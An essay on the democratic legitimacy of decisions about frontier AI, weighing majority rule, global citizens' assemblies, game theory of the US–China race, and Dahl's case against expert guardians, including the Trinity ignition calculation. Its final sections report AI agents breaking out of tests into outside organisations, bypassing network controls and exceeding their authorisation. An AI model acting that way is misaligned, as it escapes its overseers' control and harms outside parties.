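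In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin concluded that the principle must include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which would give almost everybody a vote on almost everything. He reasoned that nobody can list the people a decision will affect before knowing what the decision is, and that depends partly on who votes. If only Americans vote on AI, the choice may be between more and fewer data centres in Texas. If Kenyans vote too, the ballot may include a proposal to share the profits with Africa, which would give Kenyans a large stake in the result. Letting almost everybody vote seems absurd for British school meals, but much less so for superintelligence, which could kill or enrich people in every country.

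Arash Abizadeh starts from coercion instead, arguing in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008) that a state may use force on free people only if they can take part in justifying it. Border guards use force on foreigners, so foreigners should have a say in border laws. This rule usually includes fewer people than the all-affected principle, since a cheaper rival may ruin a shopkeeper without coercing him. In the case of AI, a ban on training large models coerces the developer. Permitting development also involves coercion, so citizens can claim a vote on it. A developer who endangers a bystander does not coerce her, but the state already uses force to protect the developer, and the police would arrest her if she walked into the data centre to switch it off. Foreigners whom those police will never meet have a weaker claim to a vote.

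The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit thinks that people can lose their freedom even when nobody interferes with them. His example in *Republicanism* (1997) is a slave whose kindly master leaves him alone. The slave is still at the master's mercy, so he has reason to flatter him and watch his moods. For Pettit, people are free only when nobody has uncontrolled power over them, and laws meet this condition when citizens share control of the government and can contest what it does. The argument applies to AI companies even if they behave well. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) quotes Altman's view that the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the benefits of AI, and objects, as Cooper did, that nobody elected him. Even if the bargain is a good one, Pettit would object if people had no way to check the person making it, just as he would object to a government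 agency that nobody could check.

Other democrats care most about equal standing. Niko Kolodny argued in *Rule Over None II* (2014) that people with more say over common decisions stand above those with less, and that this is a reason for complaint even if the superiors govern well. New Global Politics' *Democratizing AI* similarly places the value of democracy in a free and equal procedure, which wider access to AI cannot replace. Wielinga and Buijsman, in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, prefer this kind of argument to one based on good results, because it still applies when a few experts would choose better. But a coin toss would treat everyone equally too, so the argument also needs a reason to count people's opinions.

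Finally, some democrats deny that there are experts on moral questions whose verdict everyone else must accept. An engineer may know better than a nurse how likely a model is to escape control, but her training does not make her an authority on whether curing cancer would justify a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. DemNext's *AI governance*, from an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, holds that neither company owners and workers, nor experts, nor politicians can settle "inherently political and societal dilemmas" alone. Even if some people reason better about morality than others, the argument may still hold if nobody can identify them by a test that others have reason to trust. The political scientist Robert Dahl raised this as one of the difficulties for guardianship, or rule by people chosen for their knowledge or virtue.

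The argument for a vote depends both on the absence of moral specialists and on the fact that people cannot choose separately how much of a worldwide danger to face. From the first point alone, a libertarian can infer that each person should decide individually.

### Whether to build it at all

Lazar and Pascal (2024) draw the boldest conclusion from these ideas in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, arguing that the people of a democracy should decide whether to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) at all. Seth Lazar is a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alex Pascal advised President Biden on domestic policy. They define AGI as a system that can do any mental task at least as well as the median person. Such a system could change economies, politics and culture more than any earlier invention, so they think the public should be asked whether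 it wants AGI before the debate turns to safeguards. They argue that AGI's arrival is a choice, and cite human cloning as evidence that societies can slow or stop a technology.

Even if the public approved transformative AI, it would still need control over what followed. Lazar and Pascal write that "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control", because whoever invites the inputs also sets the agenda. They expect that when a company has raised tens of billions of dollars, its investors will prevail wherever profit conflicts with the public interest, for example over how to collect and filter training data. They therefore want a well-funded public developer to work alongside the private ones.

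Lazar and Pascal also fear that AGI would end self-government because it would be good at governing. Officials might first let a system apply rules, then draft them, and eventually choose a society's priorities. Each step could look sensible, but by the end citizens would no longer rule. This danger makes a public decision more urgent, but it also raises a difficulty for Lazar and Pascal. Mill held that people may not sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give it up. Similarly, if AGI would end self-government, a majority might not be entitled to approve it.

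People adopted the printing press and electricity without a vote, and requiring public approval for each invention in advance would probably have delayed some good ones. Lazar and Pascal can answer that AGI is a much larger change, but somebody must then judge, before anyone has seen their effects, which inventions are large enough to need public approval. A critic might add that leaving AGI alone is already a democratic decision, because elected legislatures could restrict it at any time. That would be a good answer in a country whose parliament had debated a ban and rejected it, but it is unconvincing while most voters and legislators have never faced the question.

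Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at Edinburgh, asks for less. In *Testimony of Prof. Shannon Vallor* (2023), she told a US Senate committee that power always needs social and political legitimation when it extends beyond a person's private conduct and significantly affects other people's opportunities, welfare or liberties. She exempted the many uses of AI that do not affect basic liberties. Legitimation can come from legislation, professional standards, shared norms and, to some extent, market incentives. A strict and well-enforced licensing law might therefore satisfy her, even if the public never voted on AGI.

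Vallor's principle goes further than the harm principle because it includes lost opportunities as well as harm. Taken literally, it would cover a supermarket that opens in a small town and ruins the grocer. She could accept this, since planning and competition law already govern supermarkets. She objects that nothing comparable governs AI, and she blames politicians, who are responsible for restraining companies, more than the companies themselves. Vallor also distrusts companies that offer protection from existential risk if governments leave them alone. She compares this offer with the promises of unaccountable monarchs. Locke thought no sensible person would accept such promises, writing that people who took care to avoid polecats and foxes would hardly think it safe to be devoured by lions.

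In November 2026, Lovely returned to the question of whether to build AI at all. Amodei had denied wanting people to surrender their free will to AI and had said that legitimate democratic processes should govern it. Lovely asked in reply whether Americans would vote to build a technology designed to replace their labour, and whether any public, in a referendum or a citizens' assembly, would allow AI systems to improve themselves. He complained that companies ask people how to adjust AI but never whether to build it, and Amodei's other statements fit that complaint. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that society must have a say in how people use the technology. He had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February that representative government might contribute to Claude's principles, though not yet, because legislatures are so slow.

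Anthropic's public consultation on Claude's principles shows that a company can use public input to improve a product without sharing power. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, notes that a model trained on the public's principles gave less biased answers in some areas than the standard one. Yet a small internal team wrote the new principles that Anthropic published in January 2026, with help from a few outside experts and the model itself. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) argues that publishing such a document makes a company more transparent but doesn't give it democratic authority. In 1969 the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein described a ladder of citizen participation that runs from manipulation up to citizen control. She placed consultation on the middle rungs, among the forms she considered tokenism, and Mushkani and colleagues think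 AI companies rarely go higher.

Lovely compares Amodei to an entrepreneur who invented nuclear weapons and was merely open to letting governments have a say in their use. The comparison is fair about the power involved, but it understates Amodei's reason for hesitating. He told CBS that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a company could. That worry is relevant to which public body should decide, but it doesn't justify letting a company decide in the meantime.

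Austin reports that 63 per cent of Americans favour a pause to put safeguards in place, which gives limited support to Lovely's prediction that the public would refuse. The democratic argument does not depend on that prediction, because people were entitled to be asked even if they would have said yes.

### What the outvoted have agreed to

The healthy young man might vote against an early launch of superintelligence and lose. Locke would say he had still consented, because people who stay in a country tacitly accept its majorities. David Hume answered in 1748 that this was like saying a man consents to a captain's rule by remaining on the ship, although he was carried aboard asleep and would drown if he left. A discontented citizen can sometimes emigrate, but emigrating would not protect him from a worldwide danger.

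Defenders of majority rule have a stronger case if they admit that people who are outvoted have not consented to the decision. Jeremy Waldron's *Law and Disagreement* (1999) defends majority decision as a fair way to act together when people need one policy and disagree about what it should be. Each person's view counts equally, and no rule can give anyone more influence without giving someone else less. Only one policy on superintelligence can prevail, and without a vote the developer chooses it. People who are outvoted still lose under majority rule, but nobody has treated their judgement as inferior.

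Giving everyone an equal vote is a good reason to accept the procedure, but it does not allow a majority to do anything it likes. If 51 villagers voted to play Russian roulette on the other 49, the equal vote would not justify it. A vote to launch superintelligence is less outrageous because the majority endangers itself too. Still, a country with many old and sick voters might choose a gamble that is good for them and bad for the young.

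Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. This principle is hard to apply to the seriously ill woman and the young man, because he has more years to lose and she has less time to wait. Someone would have to decide which of them has the larger stake, which is close to deciding whether to launch.

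Majority rule is also fairer when the losers can try again. Opponents of a tax can campaign to repeal it, but nobody can reverse a launch that kills everyone. Voters who choose to wait can change their minds next year, although the sick woman may have died by then. For most people, then, a mistaken vote to launch is harder to correct than a mistaken vote to wait, which is a reason to require more agreement for launching than for waiting.

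Democratic governments constantly authorise risks on behalf of people who object. They set speed limits, license nuclear power stations and go to war, and some of the citizens who die as a result voted against these policies. A libertarian can consistently hold that no majority may do this, but must then condemn every existing state as well as a public vote on AI. A more moderate critic can accept speed limits and still argue that extinction is too large a risk for 51 per cent to impose. Masley's fear that majorities will force their idea of a good life on everyone else is most relevant to votes about what a chatbot may say, where dissenters could safely have a different chatbot.

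### Which public?

A vote cannot settle who is entitled to vote, because someone must first decide who can take part in it. National borders usually determine this. Even if all 340 million Americans could vote on superintelligence, they would be only about 4 per cent of the people exposed to it. The other 96 per cent would have no more control over those voters than Americans now have over Amodei and Altman.

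The all-affected principle would give these foreigners a vote, but Abizadeh's rule would exclude most of them because American law does not coerce them. Pettit's argument supports some protection for them, since a country that could endanger the whole world would have power over people who cannot check it. Treaties and international courts might provide that protection without a worldwide election. Goodin suggested that where it is impossible to give everyone affected a vote, countries might accept limits on what they do to outsiders or compensate them.

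Governments already speak for their citizens abroad, but unevenly. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* describes the UN Security Council's meeting on AI in September 2026, at which the chief executives of AI companies spoke. Nobody from the Global South or civil society spoke, apart from the representatives of member countries. Official delegates also represent people poorly when those people cannot choose their government. The all-affected principle supports giving the people of China a say, but the Communist Party's vote at the United Nations may not reflect what they want.

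Future people are harder to include, because they cannot vote and the decision may determine whether they exist. If humanity lasts a long time, they will vastly outnumber the living, so counting their interests equally would make everyone now alive a tiny minority in a decision about their own lives. A government could appoint someone to speak for them, as Wales has done with a Future Generations Commissioner, who can advise public bodies but not overrule them. Such a commissioner would probably recommend patience on superintelligence, because people born in 2200 would lose everything if humanity died out but very little if cures arrived ten years late.

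None of this is a reason to leave the decision with a few companies, which represent foreigners and future people even less than a national electorate does. Landemore points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions for themselves, and that later generations kept them and corrected the exclusion. A national vote on AI could be a similar beginning, though the analogy is weaker for a launch that might leave no later generation to correct its mistakes.

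### Development and public use

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), Syracuse University philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. Himmelreich argues that this call does not answer any demand for legitimation. Officials have to be legitimate because they give orders. A welfare office that uses software to cut off a family's benefits must be able to justify its authority to that family. A company that trains a model gives the family no orders, so on this view the public has nothing to legitimise until someone with authority uses the model.

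In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes giving citizens roughly that much power through a council of 100 Americans chosen at random for two-year terms. After three months of briefing, the council would select three sets of principles for AI models, and a company would have to train its models on one of them to win certain federal contracts. Companies could decline the contracts and train whatever models they liked. Frazier expects few to refuse such lucrative business and thinks private customers might adopt the same standard. Even so, the council would decide how a government's chatbot behaves but have no say over whether anyone builds a more powerful one.

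The Hugging Face breach is good evidence against limiting democratic control to AI in public use. The agents broke out of an internal test, so AI can harm people outside a company before any official or customer has used it. Democracies have also made rules for research. In 1976, a board of ordinary residents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, set conditions for genetic experiments in the city. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) calls this a forgotten blueprint for AI. But the breach supports public control only over development that is dangerous to outsiders. Someone who trains a small model to translate Welsh endangers nobody, and Himmelreich's objection to public involvement seems right in that case.

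Himmelreich also argues that broad participation would duplicate existing institutions, use up resources and be morally short-sighted. Meetings about every stage of design would favour people with time to attend, and the participants might overlook those who stayed at home. He would rather make existing government more democratic. His argument is a serious objection to a permanent round of citizens' panels, but a much weaker one to what Lazar and Pascal want most, because an elected legislature could decide whether to permit AGI without any new institution. One can therefore accept both arguments.

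The claim of duplication also assumes that existing institutions do their job. Vallor told the Senate that authorities often already had suitable rules but were not enforcing them. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reject eight sceptical arguments as misconceptions, though they grant that democratising AI may have drawbacks.

### An assembly for the whole world

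Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, want a global citizens' assembly to set the pace of frontier AI. They published their proposal, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026), on 23 September 2026, eleven days after Amodei had called for companies to slow the improvement of their models. A citizens' assembly is a body of people drawn by lot who hear evidence, deliberate and recommend or decide. This one would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. Patel and Wilson (2025) had made a similar case the year before in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, when organisers were already setting up a global assembly on climate.

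Landemore had described a route to such an assembly in her August essay on the wider question of what AI is for. AI companies would begin by using their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do. This could produce a draft within months. People from around the world would then discuss and revise the draft online, with AI systems as facilitators. Countries would hold their own assemblies and, where possible, referendums. Finally, a global assembly, which she thinks the United Nations should convene, would approve, amend or replace the text.

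Landemore admits that chatbot users don't represent humanity as a whole and that AI systems might distort what they say. The Economist compared 25 leading models with a survey of values in 88 countries and found that the models often gave more extreme answers than the average respondent. Some gave answers more secular or individualist than those of any society. Landemore would therefore report disagreements between regions and let the slower human discussions correct the quick draft. No court could enforce the result, but campaigners could cite it as a standard, as they do the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Governments that ignored it would face some consequences, perhaps losing access to chips or joint safety research.

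Choosing the assembly by lottery could make it more representative than any meeting of governments, but its membership might surprise the countries that matter most. If organisers chose 1,000 people in proportion to population, about 175 would be Chinese and only 42 or 43 American. American politicians could easily dismiss its verdict as foreign. The Chinese members might hesitate to contradict a government they must go home to, and that government might not let anyone else choose them.

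The assembly would also need a suitable task. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are good at judging how much risk a society should bear to achieve its aims, and at reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted properly. They are badly placed to diagnose technical failures or run an emergency response, which need speed and specialised knowledge. In deciding the pace of AI, ordinary people can judge how much danger to accept for earlier cures, but they would need inspectors to tell them how dangerous a model is and whether a laboratory is secretly training a stronger one.

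### Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma

Landemore and Tang think the assembly could slow the race because most people misunderstand what kind of race it is. They describe one race between companies inside another between the United States and China, each feeding the fear that anyone who slows down will lose. They compare both races to a stag hunt, after a parable of Rousseau's, rather than to the prisoner's dilemma many observers see, in which each side does best to race whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, a group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but the stag then escapes. All of them prefer the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he doubts the others.

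The two games can differ in a single number. Suppose each country can either pace its AI development or race. These illustrative figures show how much it values each outcome.

| Outcome for one country | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 4 | 4 |
| It races while its rival paces | 5 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It paces while its rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country gains by racing both against a rival that paces (5 instead of 4) and against one that races (2 instead of 0). Both therefore race and get 2, although both would prefer 4. Proof that the rival is pacing does not help, because the country still does better by racing. Somebody must change the payoffs, for example by punishing whoever races. In the stag hunt, a country that is sure its rival will pace does better by pacing too, so assurance can be enough.

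How much assurance a country needs depends on what it fears. Let *p* be the chance that the rival paces. In the stag hunt above, pacing is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pacing is better if

4*p* > 2 + *p*,

which means that *p* must exceed two-thirds. If the country thinks falling behind would be a disaster, worth −10 instead of 0, *p* must exceed 12/13, or about 92 per cent. Two governments could both prefer a shared slowdown and still race because neither trusted the other that much.

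A promise would not supply this trust. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that in some stag hunts a player who intends to defect still wants the other to cooperate. In the table, a country that races gets 3 if its rival paces and only 2 if the rival races, so it has a reason to promise restraint whatever it plans to do. Landemore and Tang therefore ask for verification and a witness whom all sides believe. They welcome the independent evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit, but doubt that evaluators who work for the companies and apply the companies' own limits on risk could reassure a rival government. An independent assembly might be a more credible witness, provided it had its own inspectors.

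Whether the United States and China are in a stag hunt depends on how their leaders compare a lead with a shared slowdown. Suppose a safe lead is worth 6 and a shared slowdown 4, and racing alone carries some chance of losing control of the technology. If leaders value that disaster at 0, the same as losing the race, they will prefer a shared slowdown only if the chance of disaster exceeds one in three. If they value it at −20, a chance above about 8 per cent is enough. A leader who thought a race would probably kill everyone should stop even if the rival did not. Two governments with the same technology can therefore be playing different games if one takes the danger less seriously.

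Public statements from September 2026 give Landemore and Tang limited support. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk backed Amodei's call, which fits a stag hunt between companies, though Altman has since stressed that pacing does not mean stopping. Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated. China's foreign ministry warned against fearmongering and "vicious competition", partly in response to Amodei's wish to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. Governments may exaggerate their confidence in public, but neither response suggests a government that would gladly hold back if the others did.

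The two countries also start from different positions. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 per cent and China's at 15 per cent. An American government might therefore value winning at 5 while a Chinese one valued it at 3. The United States would then race whatever China did, and China, expecting this, would race as well. The assurance mechanism fails if even one government prefers winning to a shared slowdown. The American lead does help safety in one way, because the United States could slow down for a while without falling behind. Amodei relies on this when he says that democratic countries can slow their AI companies by no more than their lead over China.

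The two governments agreed in November 2024 not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. The Korea Times takes this as a precedent, but that promise was much easier to make than one to limit the pace of their best laboratories, because neither side had to give up a lead or submit to inspection. An assembly could help more if leaders in both capitals already wanted to slow down but feared that voters or rivals would call them weak. If either government simply wanted to win, it would also have to face a penalty for racing, which an assembly drawn by lot could recommend but not impose.

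## The case for deciding by experts or trustees

Some people would have experts, rather than a global assembly, set the pace of AI. They think some choices about AI are too technical for voters, too urgent for legislatures or too secret for public debate, and they do not trust markets to make them either. They would leave these choices to trustees, who decide on other people's behalf and are supposed to put those people's interests before their own.

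### The guardians' case

Nuclear weapons made the case for deciding by experts hard for modern democracies to dismiss. In 1953, amid reports that the Soviet Union had tested a hydrogen bomb, Dahl edited a book of essays on atomic energy. Arms Control Wonk (2016) quotes his own essay from the book, which accepts as fact that democratic processes do not work effectively for atomic policy. Officials kept many of the relevant facts secret, and a crisis might leave no time to consult anyone.

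Dahl returned to the problem in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* (1985). That March he gave a lecture drawn from the book in Santiago, then under General Pinochet's military government. *Las armas nucleares* (Dahl 1985), the published Spanish text, sets out the case for guardians before attacking it. According to that case, good government requires an understanding of what is right, knowledge of how the world works, and virtue, by which Dahl meant the ability and will to pursue the public good. Few subjects are as complex as nuclear weapons, and none could hurt so many people if rulers got it wrong. Supporters of guardianship say that the scientists and officers who manage the weapons have enough, though not perfect, knowledge and virtue. If they do not, society could find and train people who do. Dahl warned against rejecting the idea merely because brutal regimes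 had used it as an excuse, since they had used democratic ideals the same way.

In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), Robert Dahl gave the argument for rule by experts to an imaginary speaker called Aristos. Aristos points out that democrats already exclude children from voting because children are not competent to govern. Democrats therefore accept that power requires competence, and disagree with Aristos only about how much. He thinks most adults also lack the competence to decide on a subject like nuclear strategy.

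The same reasoning applies to AI. An engineer who has spent months testing an unreleased model knows things about it that no voter could know. The model might develop a dangerous ability between elections, and a public debate about its weaknesses could show attackers how to exploit them.

### Why technical knowledge is not enough

Dahl replied that choices about nuclear weapons are moral as well as technical. No one can learn from physics or military training whether a country may risk nuclear war to deter an enemy, what it may aim its missiles at, or when surrender would be better than fighting on. In a German war game in 1962, strikes on purely military targets killed an estimated 10 to 15 million people. An analyst can produce that estimate but has no special authority to say whether any military aim would justify the deaths. Dahl thought working on such plans might even dull a person's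 moral sense.

He also doubted the experts' practical judgement. Each specialist knows one subject well, but a policy draws on many, and specialists rely on assumptions about human behaviour that their training does not test. American planners put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, despite critics' warnings that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, and arms control became harder. As late as 1982, the military centre that warns of attacks on North America had no reliable emergency power supply.

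Experts have even less of an advantage when a decision involves risk. Dahl described an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would certainly save 200. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most people chose to save 200 for certain, but most switched to the gamble when the researchers described the same options in different words. Sophisticated respondents switched as often as naive ones.

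Dahl then imagined two nuclear strategies. The first would probably prevent war indefinitely, but if it failed, almost no American would survive. The second was much less likely to prevent war, but a war would kill about a quarter of the population. If the chance of war were 10 per cent under the first and 40 per cent under the second, each would kill about a tenth of Americans on average. Someone who cared most about the nation's survival might still prefer the second. Dahl said that such choices have no expert answer.

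A democracy can still use experts. Voters can delegate a task to a central bank or a drug regulator and later take it back. Guardians would hold their power permanently, and people who wanted it back would have to revolt. Dahl feared that rulers in that position would become corrupt and that their subordinates would stop telling them the truth.

Shaveko argues in *The democracy and substantive justice* that these arguments fail because governing requires virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of than others. Dahl could accept that people differ in skill and still object that no one has found a reliable way to identify good guardians or remove bad ones. His claim that a people can learn from its mistakes is a weaker part of his defence, because a people could not learn from a fatal launch of superintelligence.

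### A right to competent decisions

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, the philosopher Jason Brennan (2011) argues that citizens have a right against incompetent rulers, and that voters are rulers too. He compares voters to a jury. Suppose jurors convict a man without listening to the evidence, or because they believe a conspiracy theory, or because he is a Muslim. The government should not enforce their verdict, even if he is guilty. The same jurors may have decided all their other cases well, but that would not justify enforcing this verdict, because the man's own life and freedom are at stake.

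Brennan concludes from such cases that it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to change their prospects significantly, through an incompetent or morally unreasonable decision. He calls this the competence principle. Elections can do all of these things to people who voted the other way or could not vote, so he favours limiting the vote to citizens who can show some competence, perhaps by passing an exam.

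Another philosopher, David Estlund, warns against assuming that expertise gives anyone a right to rule. A nutritionist may know which diet would be best for a man but has no right to force him to follow it. To experts who claim such a right, Estlund would say, "You may know better, but who made you boss?" Cooper asked Amodei a similar question on television. Brennan answers that his principle gives nobody a right to rule and only disqualifies people who would govern badly.

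Estlund also thinks reasonable people could reject any test of competence, because they would disagree about what it should measure and those who passed might share a hidden bias. Brennan concedes that restricting the vote may be unjust for this reason, but considers it less unjust than letting incompetent people rule. *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* replies that a restricted electorate could still decide badly. It puts more of the responsibility on political parties, since voters can choose competently with little effort if every party on the ballot is sound.

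The competence principle is about force, so it does not directly cover a company that trains a model. But Brennan defends it partly by saying that nobody should expose others to undue risk through careless decisions, and that reason applies to companies and to each decision separately. OpenAI employs highly skilled engineers, but their general competence would be a poor excuse if they had failed to isolate the test that led to the breach at Hugging Face. Brennan's argument is therefore an objection to careless experts as well as to ignorant voters.

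### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is one of the best examples for supporters of guardianship. In 1942 about eight physicists met at Berkeley under Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air. An atomic bomb splits heavy nuclei, but its heat might also make light nuclei fuse. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. That energy might heat the surrounding air enough to cause more fusion, until the reaction had spread around the world. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, credit Teller with both raising this fear and spreading it.

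Oppenheimer was worried enough to go to Michigan to see his superior, Arthur Compton, who was on holiday there. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates the visit to July 1943, but Hans Bethe, who was in the Berkeley group, remembered it as 1942. Meanwhile Bethe, an authority on fusion, checked whether nitrogen nuclei could react in this way. In an interview in Horgan (2015), *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he recalled finding it "just incredibly unlikely" and said that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. Teller later had Emil Konopinski study the problem more thoroughly at Los Alamos.

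Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculation in report LA-602, which remained secret until 1973. The report is dated August 1946, a year after the first bomb test, so it may not exactly match the reasoning that had reassured the scientists before the test. The three physicists compared the energy that hot air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose. The reaction could spread only if the gains exceeded the losses. Electrons in very hot air give off radiation, most of which escapes because air is transparent. Since nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react, the three deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that nuclei would fuse whenever they collided hard enough, and that every fusion would release about as much energy as the most worrying reaction could.

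Even with these assumptions, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin became uncomfortably small at slightly more than 100 billion degrees, where the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. But no bomb then planned could have heated enough air to that temperature. The reaction would have needed a ball of air at least 57 metres in radius, and heating it would have taken the complete fission of more than 1,000 tonnes of uranium or plutonium. The first test bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. In still larger volumes, radiation would have drawn extra energy from the electrons by colliding with them, an effect that Compton himself had discovered.

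Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the report's summary, where the three physicists concluded that a self-spreading reaction was unlikely to start at any temperature. They still recommended further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 1979, two scientists at the Livermore laboratory ruled out such a reaction in the Earth's air or oceans under any circumstances. They found that igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and about 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as seawater contains.

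The fear that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere was so familiar within the project that Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on it just before the first test, Trinity, in July 1945. In Harvard Gazette's *Now I have become death, the destroyer of the worlds* (2025), the physicist Emilio Segrè recalls briefly thinking, when the flash came, that this might be happening. James Conant, a senior administrator of wartime science, had the same thought. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, later found no evidence that the scientists had raised the danger with America's civilian leaders. But according to Nautilus, Hitler's armaments minister, Albert Speer, discussed it with Hitler after failing to get a clear answer from the physicist Werner Heisenberg.

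There is no record of a separate decision to accept the risk. Compton and Oppenheimer chose to continue while their colleagues worked on the calculations. By 1945 the leading physicists considered the question settled, and the test went ahead under Oppenheimer and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the army. Bethe told Horgan that his only worry at Trinity was that the bomb would fizzle because of a part he had helped to design.

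### The story of an acceptable probability

In a more dramatic version, Compton chose how large a risk of destroying the world he would accept. This version comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in a Sunday newspaper supplement in 1959. Nautilus gives Compton's limit as three chances in a million, while Horgan gives the odds as slightly less than one in three million, about nine times smaller. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities", because it was impossible.

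Many of Buck's quotations from Compton repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, so it is unclear how much he told her himself. In the memoir, Compton wrote that he and Oppenheimer had agreed not to make the bombs unless the calculations showed reliably that the bombs could not make the air or the sea explode. He did not give an acceptable probability of such an explosion.

If the documented account is right, the experts correctly answered a question of physics, but if Buck was right, Compton also decided how much danger everyone else should bear. A three-in-a-million chance of killing the world's population, then about 2.3 billion, amounts to 6,900 expected deaths. Compton could not have determined from physics whether defeating Germany was worth that risk. The risk also fell on people in every country. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* argues that no single state can govern nuclear weapons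 democratically, because everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it.

The physicists' success does not show that people should always trust such calculations. In 1942, the same group thought an atomic bomb might easily ignite liquid deuterium, but later found that igniting it would be very difficult. Before an underwater bomb test in 1946, Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who worked outside nuclear physics, warned that even the best minds could not imagine everything that might happen in unfamiliar territory. A separate team with no stake in the bomb could have checked the calculations for Trinity, though the project's secrecy would have made this hard.

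People have revived the comparison for AI. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, a 2026 forum post, examines how Zhao used the ignition story in a comment for an open letter on slowing AI development. But the physicists could assume the worst wherever they were unsure and still show that the reaction would lose energy. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a superintelligence would behave, so an expert who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 per cent has no similar calculation to support that estimate.

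### Companies as trustees

Frontier developers now act as self-appointed trustees for the public. They write policies that describe dangerous abilities, test their own models for those abilities and decide what to do about the results. In 2026 they slowed down for safety several times, but they also changed their own rules.

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on documents called Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports.

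Anthropic did pause some work later that year. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of the riskier parts of their training for several weeks. The company could therefore restrain itself without its old promise, but outsiders no longer had a commitment to hold it to.

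Anthropic also judges whether its models have crossed the company's limits. Its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but the company concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The two findings may be consistent, because a model could help attackers without enabling them to make a new kind of weapon. But the company that decided how to apply this distinction also wanted to release the model.

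OpenAI's restraint was more visible. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities. OpenAI's own rules still allowed a restricted release, and it began releasing the model two days later, limiting the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

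Another pause followed in late September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traced it to an agent that had bypassed network controls during training and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would stop all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models that involved tools, and would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authorisation.

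Shelving a finished product is costly, so it is good evidence that a company will sometimes act against its immediate commercial interest. But OpenAI itself ran the tests, interpreted the results and decided how confident it had to be before resuming. Even if it judged well, it would still be an unaccountable guardian in Dahl's sense, because the public had not delegated the decision and could not take it back.

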